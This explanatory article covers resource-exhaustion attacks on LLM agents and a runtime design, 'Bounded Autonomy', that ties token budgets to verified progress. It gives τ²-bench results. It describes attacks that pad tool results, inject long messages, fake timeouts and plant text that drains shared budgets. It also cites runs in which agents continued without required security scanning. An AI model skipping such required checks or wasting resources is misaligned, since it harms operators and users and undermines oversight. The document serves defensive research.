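| Tool calls per task | 400 | Fees and used-up quotas at outside services |
| Time per tool call | 120 seconds | Waiting for a tool that has stopped responding |
| Time per task | 35 minutes | Slow loops that use few tokens |
| Output per model call | 16,000 or 32,000 tokens, depending on the model | Very long answers |
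| Size of a tool result | Value not listed | One result filling the context |

The runtime should count requests as they leave for the outside service, so that the count includes every layer of retries. It should also limit how many tasks, sub-agents and programs run at once.

Most agent frameworks already have some of these controls. Ye and Tan compared eight and found that all had limits on time and the number of steps, and seven fully supported token limits. None had a built-in way to set a cost budget and divide it safely among sub-agents, so developers would have to add one.

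### How Bounded Autonomy divides a task's budget

*Bounded Autonomy* routes every model and tool call through a trusted part of the runtime that the agent can't bypass. Before the task starts, the runtime loads a fixed graph of steps and their allowed sequence. For a refund, the steps might be to find the order, cancel it and return the money. The agent can change its plan within a step, but it can't add steps to get a larger budget.

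A step counts as finished only when the runtime has verified the result itself, for example by looking up the order in the company's database. A tool result containing the word "completed" isn't enough. The runtime then unlocks the next step and replaces the earlier conversation with a short list of verified facts. This prevents an oversized tool result from staying in the agent's context for the rest of the task.

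Each step gets its budget once. To estimate how much a step needs, the researchers recorded successful runs without attacks. Suppose call j used cⱼ tokens but had to reserve qⱼ. The smallest budget that would have let the whole step run is the highest value, over all its calls, of:

c₁ + c₂ + … + cⱼ₋₁ + qⱼ

For instance, if a step's three calls used 10,000, 12,000 and 14,000 tokens, the step used 36,000. But if the last call had to reserve 24,000, the step needed a budget of 46,000 to finish, because the first two calls had already used 22,000. The researchers set a budget high enough for about 95% of the recorded tasks, adjusted it for estimation errors and added 2%. Retrying a step or renaming the agent doesn't renew the budget.

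The runtime keeps 10% of the task's total cap in a separate recovery pool. If a step runs out of tokens, gets stuck in a loop or hits a temporary fault, the runtime stops normal work and settles any outstanding charges. It also checks whether the last action went through, so that the agent doesn't issue the same refund twice. The agent then tries again with a fresh context built from verified facts. The whole task gets at most three such attempts, and nothing refills the pool.

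At every point, these amounts add up to the original cap:

Cap = tokens used + tokens reserved + unspent step budgets + unassigned tokens + recovery pool

### Results with and without attacks

The researchers tested the system on 127 tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer requests in areas such as air travel, retail and banking. The baseline agent had the same graph of steps but no verified progress, token budgets or recovery pool. Without attacks, the two systems performed about equally well.

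| Model | Tasks completed, baseline → Bounded Autonomy | Average tokens, baseline → Bounded Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 76% → 76% | 179,400 → 179,800 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 83% → 86% | 139,300 → 137,400 |

Results for individual areas varied more. With Qwen, token use rose by 9.1% on telecom tasks and fell by 20.0% on banking tasks. Success on the 20 airline tasks rose from 90% to 100%, a difference of only two tasks.

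The researchers then simulated three attacks at increasing strengths: padding a tool result with repetitive text, adding long messages to the context, and blocking tool calls while returning false timeout errors. The table shows Qwen's results at each attack's highest strength.

| Attack | Average tokens, baseline → Bounded Autonomy | Saving | Tasks completed, baseline → Bounded Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
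| One tool result with 512 KiB of padding | 912,800 → about 211,000 | 76.9% | 3 percentage points lower |
| Up to four added messages of 128 KiB each | 274,700 → 212,800 | 22.5% | 57% → 43% |
| Four false timeouts | 218,300 → 207,200 | 5.1% | 43% → 48% |

The savings differ partly because some attacks added far more tokens than others. The baseline used 179,400 tokens without an attack. The large result added about 733,000 tokens to that, while the false timeouts added only about 39,000. Bounded Autonomy avoided roughly 96% of the extra tokens from the large result, 65% of those from the added messages and 29% of those from the timeouts.

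Bounded Autonomy's 22.5% saving under the message attack came with a lower task success rate. Dividing average tokens by the success rate gives about 482,000 tokens per completed task for the baseline and 495,000 for Bounded Autonomy. A company that had to repeat its failed tasks might therefore save nothing.

DeepSeek's results followed a similar pattern. At the highest strengths, Bounded Autonomy saved about 74% with the large result, 14% with the added messages and 8% with the false timeouts. It also completed fewer tasks than the baseline in all three cases.

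Recovery made a large difference. These are Qwen's results across all strengths of each attack:

| Attack | Tasks completed without recovery | With recovery | Recovery pool used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large tool result | 23% | 64% | 19% |
| Added messages | 21% | 58% | 39% |
| False timeouts | 31% | 55% | 32% |

Without recovery, Bounded Autonomy would have let these attackers stop most tasks. But the experiment may have made recovery easier than it would be in practice, because each task received the large result at most once. An attacker who controls a tool could send another large result after each restart and use up all three attempts.

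### Whether simpler limits would do as well

The main comparison has only one baseline, which lacks all of the new resource controls. The results therefore show that the controls work as a group, but not how much each one contributes, except for recovery. A simple limit on the size of tool results might have achieved much of the largest saving.

The baseline's figures allow a rough estimate of what a simple 16 KiB limit would do. The baseline used 285,500 tokens with 64 KiB of padding, about 106,000 more than normal. With 512 KiB, eight times as much padding, it used about seven times as many extra tokens. If the extra tokens kept falling roughly in proportion to the padding, a 16 KiB limit would bring the average down to between 202,000 and 206,000 tokens. Bounded Autonomy used between 201,400 and 219,300 across the four sizes of padding. The simple limit might cut off information the agent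 needed, and only a test could establish whether it does.

A size limit would not stop false timeouts, which are only 256 bytes long. A limit on repeated errors would be more relevant, but the experiment doesn't compare such a limit with the full system.

Zhang and colleagues, who studied tool results that stay in the context, also found that a simple fixed ceiling of 20,000 tokens stopped all six kinds of attack in their recordings and raised no false alarms in 1,050 harmless runs. However, the ceiling took 4.7 turns on average to act, compared with 2.3 for a rule triggered by sudden growth in the context, so the attacks did more damage before it stopped them.

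The evidence is better for tying an agent's budget to verified progress. In a test of 24 long tasks with the model Mistral Small 4, the agent completed 13 under a fixed cap of ten cents and 22 when the runtime released more money as it verified progress. The test didn't include a higher fixed cap, so part of the gain may come simply from having more to spend.

Bounded Autonomy also depends on two strong assumptions. The first is that the trusted part of the runtime remains secure, since an attacker who controlled it could change or bypass the budget. The second is that the operator can specify the steps beforehand and reliably check each one. That is realistic for refunds and flight changes, but much harder when the agent is asked to investigate an unfamiliar problem, because it discovers the necessary steps as it works.

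### How an attacker can turn a budget against its owner

A strict cap limits the bill, but it also lets an attacker stop a task by making the agent use up its allowance. Zhang and colleagues point out that a cap turns an attack that would cause runaway costs into one that causes a loss of service. A higher cap makes the task harder to stop but increases the possible financial loss.

The number of people the attack affects depends on whose budget runs out. Suppose a company's public agent can spend up to $100 a day and $2 per task. A single user could exhaust the daily budget with 50 expensive tasks and lock everyone else out. If each user could spend only $5 a day, the attacker would need 20 accounts. A per-user limit wouldn't help against text planted in a popular web page, because the spending would count against the ordinary users whose agents read it.

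The runtime can reduce the damage by saving verified work before it stops and telling the owner what used up the budget. A person can then decide whether to continue. The agent shouldn't be able to raise the cap, and the person should see the runtime's record of spending, not just the agent's explanation.

Running out of resources can also weaken security if the agent works around a step it can no longer complete. In *The Detour Is the Danger*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately made protective services such as file scanners fail, and in 41 of 249 runs the agent continued without the required protection. The runtime should therefore block an action when the budget or quota for its required check runs out, even if the agent has enough left to perform the action.
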